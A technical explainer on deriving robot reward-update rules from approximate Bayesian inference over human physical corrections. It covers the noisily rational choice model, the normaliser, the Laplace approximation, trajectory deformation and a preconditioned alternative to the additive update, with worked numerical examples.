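# Deriving reward update rules from approximate Bayesian inference over human feedback

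## The inference problem behind a reward update

Reward learning, a part of robotics and machine learning, infers what a person wants a machine to do from what the person does. The evidence may be a demonstration, a comparison between two behaviours, a physical correction, or a reward function that a designer wrote by hand. A reward function gives a number to each way of doing a task, and the machine plans the behaviour with the highest number. Many systems revise their estimate of this function with a one-line formula. One such formula, used for physical corrections, adds to the current estimate a multiple of the difference between what the person wanted and what the robot had planned. Researchers have derived this formula and several related ones from Bayes' rule, which prescribes how evidence should change a belief. All of these derivations rely on approximations, so the quality of the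 update depends on how good the approximations are.

In a 2017 conference paper, *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues describe a robot arm that carries a coffee mug too high as it moves it from a cabinet to a table. A person sees that the mug would break if it slipped, and pushes the arm down. A conventional controller yields to the push but returns to its old path once the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing until the task is over. Bajcsy and colleagues instead treat the push as evidence about what the person wants. The push has several possible explanations. The person may want the mug near the table all the way, or only on this stretch, or may care about something else that happens to change with height. They may also have knocked the arm by accident. The inference problem is to work out what the robot should believe about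 the person's wishes after the push.

### Linear rewards and noisy people

To make the question precise, researchers usually give the reward a fixed form with unknown coefficients. A feature is a measurable property of the robot's state, such as the mug's closeness to the table or how upright it is. Let ξ stand for a trajectory, the sequence of states the robot passes through, and let the feature counts Φ(ξ) be the features summed along it. The reward weights θ state how much each feature matters, and the reward of the trajectory is

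R(ξ; θ) = θ·Φ(ξ).

Suppose the high path has feature counts of 2 for closeness to the table and 9 for uprightness, while the low path that results from the push has 6 and 8, because the push also tilts the mug a little. With weights (0.1, 1), the high path has a reward of 9.2 and the low path 8.6. With weights (0.5, 1), the rewards are 10 and 11. If the person prefers the low path, then four times the weight on closeness must exceed the weight on uprightness. This constrains θ only loosely, and only within the list of features. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that the relevant features are given, so pushes cannot reveal a feature that the list lacks.

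People also make mistakes, so a single push should not eliminate any weights outright. The noisily rational model allows for error by making better trajectories exponentially more probable:

P(ξ | θ) = exp(β θ·Φ(ξ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = ∫ exp(β θ·Φ(ξ′)) dξ′.

The integral runs over every trajectory ξ′ that the person could have chosen, and it normalises the probabilities. The rationality β sets how closely the person tracks the reward. At β = 0 every trajectory is equally likely, and when β is large the person almost always picks the one with the highest reward. Only the product of β and θ enters the formula, so doubling every weight and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged. Choices alone therefore cannot distinguish strong preferences from careful execution, and a derivation has to fix either β or the scale of θ. Bajcsy and colleagues write their model without β, which amounts to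 setting it to 1.

The exponential form goes back to Luce's axiom of choice in mathematical psychology, under which people pick options in proportion to their desirability. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) offer a second justification in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They suppose that a person settles for good enough, so that the average reward of their choices falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Of the probability distributions with that average, the exponential one has the greatest entropy, so it adds no further assumption about the choice. A larger ε corresponds to a smaller β. The argument is sound, but its only input is the size of the shortfall. The exponential model has no term for systematic errors, such as always pushing too far in the same direction.

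### Why the normaliser matters

Bayes' rule combines this model of the person with whatever the robot believed beforehand:

P(θ | ξ) = P(ξ | θ) P(θ) / P(ξ).

P(θ) is the prior, the belief before the push. P(ξ | θ), read as a function of θ, is the likelihood. The result, P(θ | ξ), is the posterior, which gives a probability for every possible set of weights, given what the person did.

If we drop Z(θ) from the likelihood and score each θ by the reward it assigns to the person's choice, we can infer the wrong θ. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) illustrates this with a small example. A robot can hold a cup at any angle s between 0 (horizontal) and π/2 (vertical), and a person demonstrates one angle. The robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses. If the person wants the cup horizontal, the reward is −5(s + 1), and if they want it vertical,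 the reward is −(π/2 − s).

If the person holds the cup exactly horizontal and β = 1, the horizontal hypothesis gives this choice a reward of −5 and the vertical hypothesis gives it −1.57. The exponentiated scores are 0.0067 and 0.208. A robot that compares them directly puts only 3% on "horizontal", although the person has just shown it the best possible horizontal angle. The normalisers, which can be integrated by hand here, are 0.00135 for the horizontal hypothesis and 0.792 for the vertical one. Dividing each score by its normaliser gives likelihoods of 5.0 and 0.26, which raises the belief in "horizontal" to 95%.

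The reversal occurs because the horizontal hypothesis assigns every angle a low reward, with none higher than −5. A choice is evidence only relative to its alternatives, and Z(θ) brings those alternatives into the calculation. Without Z(θ), the robot in this example favours "vertical" whatever angle the person shows.

The robot must therefore also use the right set of alternatives. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping because it is the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper packet will infer that they like flashy wrapping and high prices. If the robot had instead assumed that the shopper's only option was the packet they noticed, the probability of the purchase would have been 1 under every θ, and the posterior would have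 equalled the prior. In the worst of their simulated cases, a wrong set of alternatives led the robot towards the opposite of the true reward.

The noisily rational model also looks doubtful in how it handles the number of alternatives. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) consider two equally good paths, one left and one right around an obstacle. The model gives each a probability of 0.5, but adding two more paths on the right, nearly identical to the one already there, lowers the probability of going left to 0.25. In a browser study, 47.5% of participants went left when there was one good path on each side. With three on the right, 41% did, whereas the noisily rational model had predicted 23%. Their own model, which discounts options that resemble one another, predicted 47.5%, and the data did not contradict it. The comparison rests on 37 people choosing among drawn paths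 on a grid, which is a different task from pushing a robot arm. Still, the flaw directly affects Z(θ), because continuous spaces of trajectories are full of near-duplicates and the integral gives weight to a region partly because many similar trajectories lie in it.

### Two integrals out of reach

The cup example was easy because the person chose one number and the robot considered two hypotheses. But if we describe the motion of a seven-joint arm by its joint angles at 20 instants, each trajectory has 140 coordinates. A grid with ten values per coordinate would contain 10¹⁴⁰ trajectories, and the robot would need to sum over all of them for each θ it considered.

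Bayes' rule then demands another integral. The denominator P(ξ) is the likelihood times the prior, integrated over all possible weights, and Z(θ) sits inside the integrand. Statisticians have a standard way round an unknown denominator of this kind. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods draw samples from the posterior by moving from one value of θ to another, and each move needs only the ratio of the two posterior values:

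P(θ′ | ξ) / P(θ | ξ) = [exp(β θ′·Φ(ξ)) P(θ′)] / [exp(β θ·Φ(ξ)) P(θ)] × Z(θ) / Z(θ′).

P(ξ) cancels, but the normalisers remain because they belong to different weights. They would cancel only if Z took the same value for every θ.

Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay (2012), in *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions*, call a posterior of this sort doubly intractable because sampling is exact only after infinitely many steps, and each step requires a computation that nobody can carry out. *A Function Emulation Approach for Doubly Intractable Distributions* (2018) lists examples outside robotics, including models of social networks and of interacting points in space. Hoegerman and Losey apply the term to reward learning, where the two obstacles are the space of trajectories the person could have given and the space of rewards they could have in mind.

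### Posterior mean and MAP estimate

After computing the posterior, a robot must still choose a path. Many systems do this using a point estimate, a single value of θ used in place of the full distribution. Two point estimates are common in this field. The posterior mean is the average of θ weighted by posterior probability. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, written θ̂, is the posterior's mode, the value of θ at which the posterior is highest.

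The two agree when the posterior is symmetric with one peak, but they can differ when it is skewed. In this example, the only feature is closeness to the table, and the person chooses between a high path with feature count 0 and a low path with feature count 1. With β = 1, the normaliser is 1 + exp(θ). The robot starts from the prior shown below, and the person chooses the low path.

| Weight θ | Prior | Probability of choosing low | Posterior |
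|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.407 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.245 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.138 |

The MAP estimate is 1. The posterior mean is 1.59, because the small chance of a very strong preference pulls the average up. Suppose the low path takes longer on the next task, with a known penalty of 1.3. A robot that plans with the MAP estimate values the low path at 1 − 1.3 = −0.3 and takes the high path, while one that plans with the mean values it at about +0.29 and takes the low path. Since the reward is linear in θ, the expected reward of any path under the posterior is the mean of θ times the path's feature counts, so the mean is the right summary for maximising expected reward.

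The MAP estimate is easier to compute than the posterior mean, which requires an integral over all weights. P(ξ) does not depend on θ, so we can maximize the posterior without computing it. Z(θ) varies with θ, however, so one of the two intractable integrals remains.

### The Laplace approximation

A common tool for the integral that remains is the Laplace approximation, which replaces the integral of an exponential by the integral of a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve. Let g(x) be the exponent and x₀ the point where it is largest. Near x₀ a second-order expansion gives

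g(x) ≈ g(x₀) + ½ g″(x₀)(x − x₀)².

The first-order term is missing because the slope at a maximum is zero. The exponential of the right-hand side is a bell curve whose area is known, so

∫ exp(g(x)) dx ≈ exp(g(x₀)) √(2π / |g″(x₀)|).

In d dimensions the square root becomes (2π)^(d/2) / √det(−H), where H is the matrix of second derivatives at x₀. The approximation depends only on the height and width of the peak.

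To test the approximation on a mug's tilt, let x be the angle from upright, from −π to π, and let the only feature be cos x, which is largest when the mug stands straight. With β = 1, the normaliser is the integral of exp(θ cos x). The exponent peaks at x₀ = 0, where its second derivative is −θ, so the approximation gives exp(θ) √(2π/θ). For θ = 1 this is 6.81, against an exact value of 7.95, an error of 14%. For θ = 10 it is about 17,460, against 17,692, an error of 1.3%. A larger weight or a more rational person concentrates the integral around the peak, where the expansion is accurate.

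Inference depends on how Z changes with θ, so the ratio between the two normalisers matters more than either value. The exact ratio of Z(10) to Z(1) is about 2,224, and the Laplace approximation gives 2,562, which is 15% too high. Keeping only the height of the peak and discarding the square root gives 8,103, more than three and a half times the exact value. The width of the peak depends on θ here, so a derivation that treats it as a constant makes a further approximation.

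The method also requires the maximum to lie inside the range of integration and the second derivative there to be negative. Hoegerman and Losey's cup-angle example meets neither condition because each reward is linear in s, so its best angle lies at an end of the range and its second derivative is zero. x₀ must also be the maximum for the particular θ, which for a robot arm means planning a new best trajectory for every θ.

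### Four decisions in a derivation

Anyone deriving an update rule must first decide what counts as the person's choice. Jeon and colleagues treat a correction as a choice among all the displacements a person could have applied to the arm, but an improved trajectory as a choice between only two options, the robot's path and the better one. With two options, Z(θ) is a sum of two terms and is easy to compute. If the feedback is a hand-written reward function, the options are the other functions the designer might have written. Several pushes may also be related, and *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) treats the whole sequence, including the connections between pushes, as the evidence.

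Next, a derivation has to handle the normaliser. It can approximate it, choose alternatives that make it easy to compute, or show that it does not vary with θ. Simply leaving it out changed the result from 95% to 3% above.

Freedman and colleagues start from a uniform prior over the weights they allow to vary. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), the longer journal version of the mug work, uses a Gaussian prior centred on the robot's initial estimate, which penalises large departures from that estimate. When the robot has only a handful of pushes to learn from, the prior can matter as much as the data, as the table above suggests.

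The last decision is whether to keep a distribution or a single value. Losey and colleagues say that the robot would ideally keep the full posterior. They use the MAP estimate instead because the weights are continuous and there may be many of them, the likelihood is not Gaussian, and the arm has to respond within milliseconds to seconds, while the person's hand is still on it. With a Gaussian prior and a Laplace approximation to the normaliser, using the MAP estimate reduces Bayes' rule to adding a scaled difference in feature counts to the weights.

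## Turning a push into a likelihood

The additive update compares two whole trajectories, but a robot arm measures only the torque a hand applies at one moment. To connect the two, Bajcsy et al. and Losey et al. write down the full decision problem, which nobody can solve in real time, and simplify it until the robot can compute the likelihood of a push.

### The full problem

They model the situation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent acts over time without seeing everything that matters. The state has two parts. The robot measures x, its joint positions and velocities, while only the person knows θ, which stays constant during the task. At each step the robot applies torques u_r and the person applies torques u_h, which are zero when nobody touches the arm. The sum of the two moves the arm. The reward for one step is

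r = θ·φ(x, u_r, u_h) − λ‖u_h‖²,

where φ is the vector of features at that step. The second term charges for the person's effort, so the best robot is one that nobody has to push.

Because the robot knows x, its uncertainty reduces to a belief b(θ), which it revises by Bayes' rule after each u_h. This requires the probability of the push under every θ, and for that both papers apply the noisily rational model to torques:

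P(u_h | x, u_r; θ) = exp(Q(x, u_r + u_h; θ)) / ∫ exp(Q(x, u_r + ũ; θ)) dũ.

Q is the action value, the total reward from applying the combined torque now and acting optimally for θ afterwards. A push is likely if it leaves the arm well placed to continue. Not pushing is also an observation, and it lowers the probability of weights under which a push would have been valuable.

In an exact solution, the robot would also consider how its movements affect what the person does next, and what it could learn from the reaction. For a seven-joint arm with three features, the state has 17 dimensions. Losey and colleagues note that recent solvers could not find an exact solution within a second even for a toy problem with four dimensions.

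### Planning as if θ were about to be revealed

The first simplification assumes that the robot will know θ exactly from the next step onwards. Researchers call the resulting problem a QMDP. The value of a torque becomes an average over the current belief,

Q(x, u_r, b) = ∫ b(θ) Q(x, u_r; θ) dθ,

and the robot picks the torque with the highest average. It still updates b(θ) by Bayes' rule, so the assumption affects only planning.

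Under this assumption the robot never acts to gain information. Suppose that four stretches of the path remain, that each earns 1 if the mug is at the height the person likes and 0 otherwise, and that "high" and "low" are equally likely. If the robot hesitates for one stretch and learns the answer from the person's reaction, it earns 3 in total. If it commits to a height at once and the person lets it carry on, it earns 2 on average. A QMDP robot expects to learn θ either way, so it values committing at 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 and hesitating at 0 + 3 = 3, and it commits. The loss is smaller when people intervene unprompted, as they do with the mug. The assumption also means that the robot never plans on being helped, as intended in both papers.

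Losey and colleagues compared a QMDP robot with their final method, which adds the steps described below and keeps only a MAP estimate. In a planar simulation where θ was either 0 or 1 and the simulated person followed the torque model, the normalised regret (the reward lost relative to ideal behaviour) was 0.55 for the QMDP robot and 0.62 for the final method. They consider this difference negligible compared with the gap to a robot that does not learn. However, both robots made the QMDP assumption, so the comparison does not measure how much that assumption worsens performance. The researchers also tuned the final method's learning rate so that its first update matched the QMDP robot's, which is impossible when there is no QMDP solution to match.

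### From action values to trajectories

The robot has to solve a planning problem to evaluate Q for a single θ, and it would have to do this for every θ to apply Bayes' rule. Both papers therefore replace action values with trajectories. For control, the robot plans the trajectory ξ_r that is best under its current estimate of θ and tracks it with a controller that behaves like a spring and damper, so a person can still push the arm aside. For inference, the robot assumes that the person pushing it intends a trajectory ξ_h. The reward of ξ_h is θ·Φ(ξ_h), which the robot can compute with one dot product and no planning.

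This switch changes what a push means. Under the action-value model, someone may press the arm down briefly and trust the robot to do the rest well. The trajectory model attributes every waypoint of ξ_h to the person, including stretches where they never touched the arm. The robot's sensors record only u_h, so the robot has to construct the rest of ξ_h.

### Deforming the planned trajectory

The robot constructs ξ_h by spreading the push along its planned trajectory:

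ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U.

U has one entry per waypoint, equal to u_h at the current waypoint and zero everywhere else. The positive number μ sets the size of the deformation and the matrix A sets its shape. A defines a norm, ‖v‖²_A = vᵀAv, which measures how large a change v to a trajectory is. The formula gives the trajectory ξ that minimises

−U·(ξ − ξ_r) + (1/2μ)‖ξ − ξ_r‖²_A.

The first term favours movement in the direction of the push and the second penalises change.

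In a small example, five waypoints lie between a fixed start and a fixed goal, all at a height of 30 cm, and the person pushes down at the third. The velocity norm uses a matrix A with 2 on the diagonal, −1 directly beside it and 0 elsewhere, so vᵀAv is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring waypoints. The middle column of A⁻¹ is (0.5, 1, 1.5, 1, 0.5). If μu_h is −4 cm, the waypoints move by −2, −4, −6, −4 and −2 cm, to heights of 28, 26, 24, 26 and 28 cm.

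With the Euclidean norm, A is the identity matrix and only the third waypoint moves. If we rescale μ so that this waypoint again drops by 6 cm, the path becomes 30, 30, 24, 30, 30, and the mug drops sharply and rises again. Under the velocity norm, this change has a squared size of 72, compared with 24 for the earlier change. We can build an acceleration norm here by squaring the velocity matrix, which gives a rounder and wider dip.

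| Norm | Lowering at the five waypoints (cm) | Total lowering | Lowering at the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0, 0, 6, 0, 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Velocity | 2, 4, 6, 4, 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Acceleration | 2.8, 5.1, 6, 5.1, 2.8 | 21.8 | 2.8 |

Suppose a feature measures closeness to the table by summing how far the mug is lowered across the waypoints. The velocity norm then triples the evidence for that feature compared with the Euclidean norm. If a laptop lies under the fifth waypoint and a second feature measures how far the mug descends towards it, the same push also counts as evidence about the laptop under the velocity norm, but not under the Euclidean norm.

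The size μ affects the update too. For features that are linear in height, doubling μ doubles the feature difference ΔΦ, which has the same effect on an additive update as doubling the learning rate. If a feature levels off with distance, μ also changes how large that feature's difference is relative to the others.

### The likelihood and its effort penalty

With ξ_h in hand, both papers write the likelihood as

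P(ξ_h | ξ_r, θ) ∝ exp(θ·Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²),

leaving a normaliser that depends on θ and needs an approximation of its own. Without the penalty this would be the model of a full demonstration, in which the person most probably shows the best trajectory available. The penalty makes a modest improvement on ξ_r probable even when much better trajectories exist further away.

Suppose the person lowers the path by d centimetres and each centimetre adds θ to the reward. The likelihood is then proportional to exp(θd − λd²), a bell curve with its peak at d = θ/(2λ). With θ = 1, the most likely correction is 5 cm if λ = 0.1 and 1 cm if λ = 0.5. The weight θ that best explains a 5 cm correction is 1 if λ = 0.1 and 5 if λ = 0.5. A given correction therefore implies a stronger preference when the effort penalty λ is larger, provided that the derivation keeps the normaliser's dependence on θ and λ.

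The penalty was originally on torque, λ‖u_h‖², and both papers replace it with a penalty on distance because the deformation relates the two. That relation depends on where the push occurs. In the five-waypoint example with the velocity norm, the squared distance is 4.75 μ²u_h² for a push at the middle waypoint and 1.53 μ²u_h² at the first or last. A fixed λ therefore penalizes the same force about three times as much in the middle of the path as at either end. The penalty also uses ordinary distance, which makes the velocity-norm deformation in the table larger than the Euclidean one (76 against 36), although the velocity norm ranks them the other way round.

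### Choosing μ and A

The deformation formula comes from a paper on control, *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2017). A large μ lets small forces bend the robot's path a long way, and a μ near zero makes the path almost rigid. Letting the user choose μ is reasonable for a controller, but once ξ_h is treated as evidence, the value of μ is an assumption about how much change the person intended.

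The same paper assumes that the current force will continue over the upcoming waypoints, whereas the later learning papers set U to zero at every waypoint except the current one. The papers also use different norms. The 2017 control paper penalises jerk (the rate of change of acceleration), on the grounds that human reaching movements keep it low. Bajcsy and colleagues use an acceleration norm and leave learning the norm to future work, while Losey and colleagues use the velocity norm and note that others are possible. Neither learning paper compares its norm with an alternative.

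Zhang and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, ran such a test. They find the trajectory that changes ξ_r least, as measured by A, while passing through the corrected waypoint and keeping the start and goal fixed. This trajectory again spreads the correction through A⁻¹, but the measured position of the corrected waypoint now fixes the size, so μ disappears. That position could be measured because participants stopped the robot at a waypoint and repositioned it. A brief push against a moving, springy arm does not show where the person wanted the arm to end up.

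In their simulations, wide deformations led to lower cost in simple scenes, and narrow ones worked better as scenes became more cluttered. In clutter, wide deformations tended to change features the correction was not about, as with the laptop under the fifth waypoint. They then asked 26 students to correct an arm carrying a cup, under both the Euclidean and the velocity norm. The velocity norm produced lower cost overall, though the difference was only marginally significant in one of the two environments. Participants also rated its corrected trajectories as closer to what they had in mind. These results support the velocity norm over moving a single waypoint, but the study did not test an acceleration or jerk norm. Zhang and Dragan also acknowledge that the robot must still choose a norm in advance.

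A can be learned from data in a related problem, adapting a recorded movement to a new start and goal. According to the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), Dragan and colleagues showed in 2015 that a popular method for this task implicitly minimises change under a particular norm. A later survey, *Movement Primitives in Robotics* (2026), reports that a norm learned from demonstrations reconstructed unseen demonstrations more accurately than the default. But those demonstrations show how people adapt a movement to new endpoints, which may differ from what they mean by a push halfway through a movement.

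Other researchers do not use the deformation. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions*, treat the force as proportional to a mix of the position and velocity errors between the robot's trajectory and the desired one. The designer then chooses how to parameterise trajectories instead of choosing A, and a poor choice can make the robot perform worse than one that does not learn. Song, Liang and Zheng (2026), in *TATIC*, train a neural network to classify brief pushes as requests to guide, yield, slow, stop or switch target. The network reached a macro-F1 score of 0.904, where 1 is perfect classification in every class. Only a "guide" request comes with a direction and a distance. The deformation formula treats every push as a "guide" request, so a shove that means "stop" would still count as evidence about the path.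 The classifier distinguishes these requests, but it does not supply a likelihood for θ.

### Tests on recorded corrections

U records when a push arrives, but the trajectory likelihood assigns no probability to the decision to push at that moment. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, studied this decision using 3,585 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm placing blocks. A model that used seven features of the robot's motion predicted interventions better than one that used only a noisily rational measure of optimality. Optimality still helped predict later corrections, and the measure covered only path length, so the result is stronger evidence against that particular reward than against the exponential form. Adding timing to the position and direction of the first contact also improved inference of the person's goal, except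 when the latest corrections were included.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), a follow-up using 876 of these corrections, examined the effect of reducing a trajectory to one total. One version learned only that the corrected path as a whole was better than the planned one, while another compared the two paths at 30 matched points. With a neural network as the value function, comparing matched points reduced the mismatch between inferred and true goals, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, from 0.70 to 0.07. With a linear function, which is closer to θ·Φ, the mismatch fell only from 1.70 to 1.57, and the confidence intervals overlap. On this data, the linear form increased the mismatch more than using one total did. The study used the paths along which people actually guided the arm, so it does not test deformation.

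Even a perfectly reconstructed ξ_h can leave the reason for a correction unclear. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, placed a cup beside a laptop and generated examples of a robot moving away from both. None of the four models they trained learned that only the laptop mattered. When they kept the robot's path fixed and moved the laptop, one of the four learned a cost close to the true one. Changing μ or A would not have helped with the first set of examples, because every path that avoided the laptop also avoided the cup.

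## Deriving the additive update from a Laplace approximation and a Gaussian prior

The likelihood of an intended trajectory still contains an integral over all the trajectories the person might have intended. Bajcsy and colleagues remove it with a Laplace approximation, add a Gaussian prior on the weights, and derive the additive update in a few lines. Losey and colleagues use the same steps in the journal version. Both papers omit terms that a Laplace approximation normally keeps. Calculating those terms shows when the update stays close to Bayes' rule.

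### The published derivation

With its normaliser written out, the likelihood of one correction is

P(ξ_h | ξ_r, θ) = exp(θ·Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = ∫ exp(θ·Φ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ_r‖²) dξ.

Both papers expand the exponent inside the integral to second order around the planned trajectory ξ_r. Of the resulting Gaussian integral they keep only the height of the integrand at ξ_r. The distance penalty is zero there, so Z(θ) becomes exp(θ·Φ(ξ_r)) up to a constant factor, and the likelihood becomes

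P(ξ_h | ξ_r, θ) ≈ exp(θ·ΔΦ − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²).

The prior is a Gaussian centred on the robot's initial estimate θ̂⁰, with the same variance α for every weight:

P(θ) ∝ exp(−‖θ − θ̂⁰‖² / 2α).

Suppose the robot has received corrections numbered τ = 0 to t, and that they are independent of one another once θ is given. Their log-likelihoods then add up, and the MAP estimate is the θ that maximises

Σ_τ θ·ΔΦ_τ − ‖θ − θ̂⁰‖² / 2α.

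The effort penalty has dropped out because it does not contain θ. Setting the gradient to zero gives Σ_τ ΔΦ_τ − (θ − θ̂⁰)/α = 0, so the estimate is θ̂⁰ + α Σ_τ ΔΦ_τ. The current estimate already includes every earlier feature difference, and the robot only has to add the newest one:

θ̂ ← θ̂ + αΔΦ.

In the mug example, the feature counts for closeness and uprightness are (2, 9) on the high path and (6, 8) on the low one, so moving from high to low gives a feature difference of (4, −1). Starting from weights (0.1, 1) with α = 0.1, the update gives (0.5, 0.9). The low path now has a reward of 10.2 and the high path 9.1, so one push has reversed the robot's ranking. The push has also lowered the weight on uprightness, although the person may not have meant to tilt the mug.

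The effort penalty λ does not appear in the rule. The previous section showed that a 5 cm correction can imply a weight of 1 or 5, depending on λ, but the additive update is the same in both cases. The rationality β is also absent, because both papers fix it at 1. With β left in the model, the rule would be θ̂ + αβΔΦ, so a designer who tunes the learning rate by hand is choosing the product of the prior variance and β.

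### The full expansion

Neither paper includes the expansion, so the derivation from here to the end of the one-dimensional example was worked out for this report, except where a source is cited.

Write a trajectory near the plan as ξ = ξ_r + d. Let J, the Jacobian, be the matrix of first derivatives of Φ at ξ_r, with one row per feature and one column per trajectory coordinate. Let H, the Hessian, be the matrix of second derivatives of the reward θ·Φ at the same point. To second order, the exponent is

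θ·Φ(ξ_r) + (Jᵀθ)·d − ½ dᵀ(2λI − H)d.

Its exponential is a Gaussian in d. If the trajectory has n coordinates, completing the square and integrating gives

log Z(θ) ≈ θ·Φ(ξ_r) + ½(Jᵀθ)ᵀ(2λI − H)⁻¹(Jᵀθ) − ½ log det(2λI − H) + (n/2) log 2π.

The published derivation keeps θ·Φ(ξ_r) and treats every term after it as constant. The (n/2) log 2π term is constant, but the quadratic and determinant terms vary with θ.

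The vector Jᵀθ in the quadratic term is the slope of the reward at ξ_r for a person with weights θ. The robot chose ξ_r because it is best under θ̂, and the slope at a maximum is zero, so Jᵀθ̂ = 0. We can therefore subtract it freely and write Jᵀθ = Jᵀ(θ − θ̂). The quadratic term becomes

½(θ − θ̂)ᵀK(θ − θ̂), with K = J(2λI − H)⁻¹Jᵀ.

The quadratic term in K is zero at the current estimate and grows with the square of the distance from it, so it is negligible for small changes in the weights. It is also negligible when λ is large, since K is then roughly JJᵀ/2λ. But the prior also contributes a quadratic term, which is ‖θ − θ̂‖²/2α for the first correction, so K matters unless αK is small compared with the identity matrix.

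The quadratic term is the amount by which a person with weights θ could improve on ξ_r, net of the effort penalty. Dropping it means assuming that ξ_r remains the best available trajectory under every θ the robot considers. Hoegerman and Losey note that Laplace's method can justify replacing the normaliser with the highest exponentiated reward, with an error that vanishes as β grows. Their replacement uses the best trajectory for each θ, while the additive update uses the best trajectory for θ̂ throughout. To second order, the two differ by the quadratic term.

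The condition Jᵀθ̂ = 0 can fail if the plan presses against a joint limit or the trajectory optimiser stopped early. The slope at ξ_r is then nonzero, which leaves an additional term linear in θ. A feature with a known weight does not cause this problem, because its slope adds the same amount under every θ and the slope at ξ_r is still Jᵀ(θ − θ̂). The expansion also requires 2λI − H to be positive definite, meaning that the penalised reward falls away from ξ_r in every direction. Some weights make the reward curve upward at ξ_r, and the Gaussian integral is then infinite unless λ is large enough to compensate. The published formula still gives a finite answer in that case because it never uses the curvature.

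Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, applied the Laplace approximation to the same kind of normaliser and kept all of its terms. They learn from full demonstrations and expand around the demonstrated path instead of the robot's plan. In their log-likelihood,

½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log det(−H) − (n/2) log 2π,

g is the slope of the reward at the demonstration. The first term penalises rewards under which the demonstration lies on a slope, and the second favours rewards that fall off steeply around it. They met the valley problem too. Their solution was a dummy feature with zero slope and a Hessian of −I, whose weight they started high and drove to zero during the optimisation. For corrections, the effort penalty does the same job permanently, since it adds 2λI to the negative Hessian.

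### When the determinant can be ignored

The determinant term measures how narrow the peak around ξ_r is in all directions together. It is constant if every feature with an unknown weight changes linearly with the trajectory, because θ then does not enter H. Otherwise we can compare slopes. For the weight on feature k, the published log-likelihood has slope ΔΦ_k. For large λ, the omitted determinant changes that slope by about

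−tr(∇²Φ_k)/4λ,

where the trace adds up the feature's curvature over all trajectory coordinates. The determinant is safe to ignore if this quantity is much smaller than ΔΦ_k. An arm with 140 coordinates needs a larger λ than a single curvature would suggest, because the contributions accumulate.

Ignoring the determinant can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose the trajectory is a single number x and the only feature is −½x², which rewards staying at zero. Let θ̂ = 1 and λ = α = 1. The robot plans x = 0 and the person moves it to 0.5. The feature difference is −0.125, so the additive update lowers the weight to 0.875. The exact normaliser is √(2π/(2 + θ)), and including it raises the weight to 1.04. Under θ = 1, the model's typical deviation from zero is 0.58. A deviation of 0.5 is slightly smaller, which suggests that the person cares slightly more about staying at zero than the estimate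 implied.

A robot should not always include the determinant. Suppose there are 20 such coordinates, the feature is −½ times the sum of their squares, and the person moves one coordinate by 0.5. The exact calculation now raises the weight from 1 to 2.91, because the 19 undisturbed coordinates count as evidence of great care. Under the model, a person chooses every coordinate with some random error. But with physical corrections, the robot constructs ξ_h by deforming its own plan, so the 19 coordinates show no error because of how ξ_h was constructed, not because the person was precise. Leaving the determinant out is the smaller mistake in that case.

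The determinant also carries most of the information about the overall size of θ. If the robot learns every weight, then Jᵀθ̂ = 0 implies Kθ̂ = 0, and the quadratic term does not restrict doubling or halving θ̂. Doubling the weights leaves the best trajectory unchanged and only narrows the peak around it, making deviations less probable. Fixing one weight in advance removes most of this problem because the fixed weight sets the scale.

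### The preconditioned update

If we keep the quadratic term, drop the determinant and hold K at its value for θ̂, the log-posterior after the first correction is

θ·ΔΦ − ½(θ − θ̂)ᵀK(θ − θ̂) − ‖θ − θ̂‖²/2α.

Setting its gradient to zero gives

θ̂ ← θ̂ + (I/α + K)⁻¹ΔΦ.

This update multiplies the feature difference by a matrix, called a preconditioner in optimisation, instead of the number α used in the additive update. When K is small, the matrix reduces to αI, which gives the additive update. Each correction adds its K to the I/α term in the formula for later corrections, so the steps get shorter as evidence accumulates.

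K is approximately the covariance of the feature counts that the model predicts for a person with weights θ̂. Its off-diagonal entries record which features tend to change together when someone moves the arm. Suppose that lowering the mug usually tilts it, so that closeness and uprightness have

K = [1, −0.5; −0.5, 1],

and that a push produces ΔΦ = (0.6, −0.3). With α = 10, a weak prior, the additive update changes the two weights by (6, −3) and teaches the robot that tilting is desirable. The preconditioned update changes them by (0.53, −0.03). It attributes nearly all of the tilt to the lowering, because a person who cares only about height would produce this same combination. With α = 1, the changes are (0.6, −0.3) and (0.28, −0.08), and the prior prevents a full separation.

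Another reason to prefer the matrix is that it can correct for a change of units. If a designer measures a feature in centimetres instead of metres, its count becomes 100 times larger, and its weight should become 100 times smaller. With α unchanged, the additive update instead makes the change in the weight 100 times larger, so the effect on the reward is 10,000 times larger. K grows by the same factor, so the preconditioned update corrects for the change of units once the evidence outweighs the prior. Losey and colleagues avoid the problem by scaling all features to the same sensitivity beforehand, which makes that scaling part of the prior.

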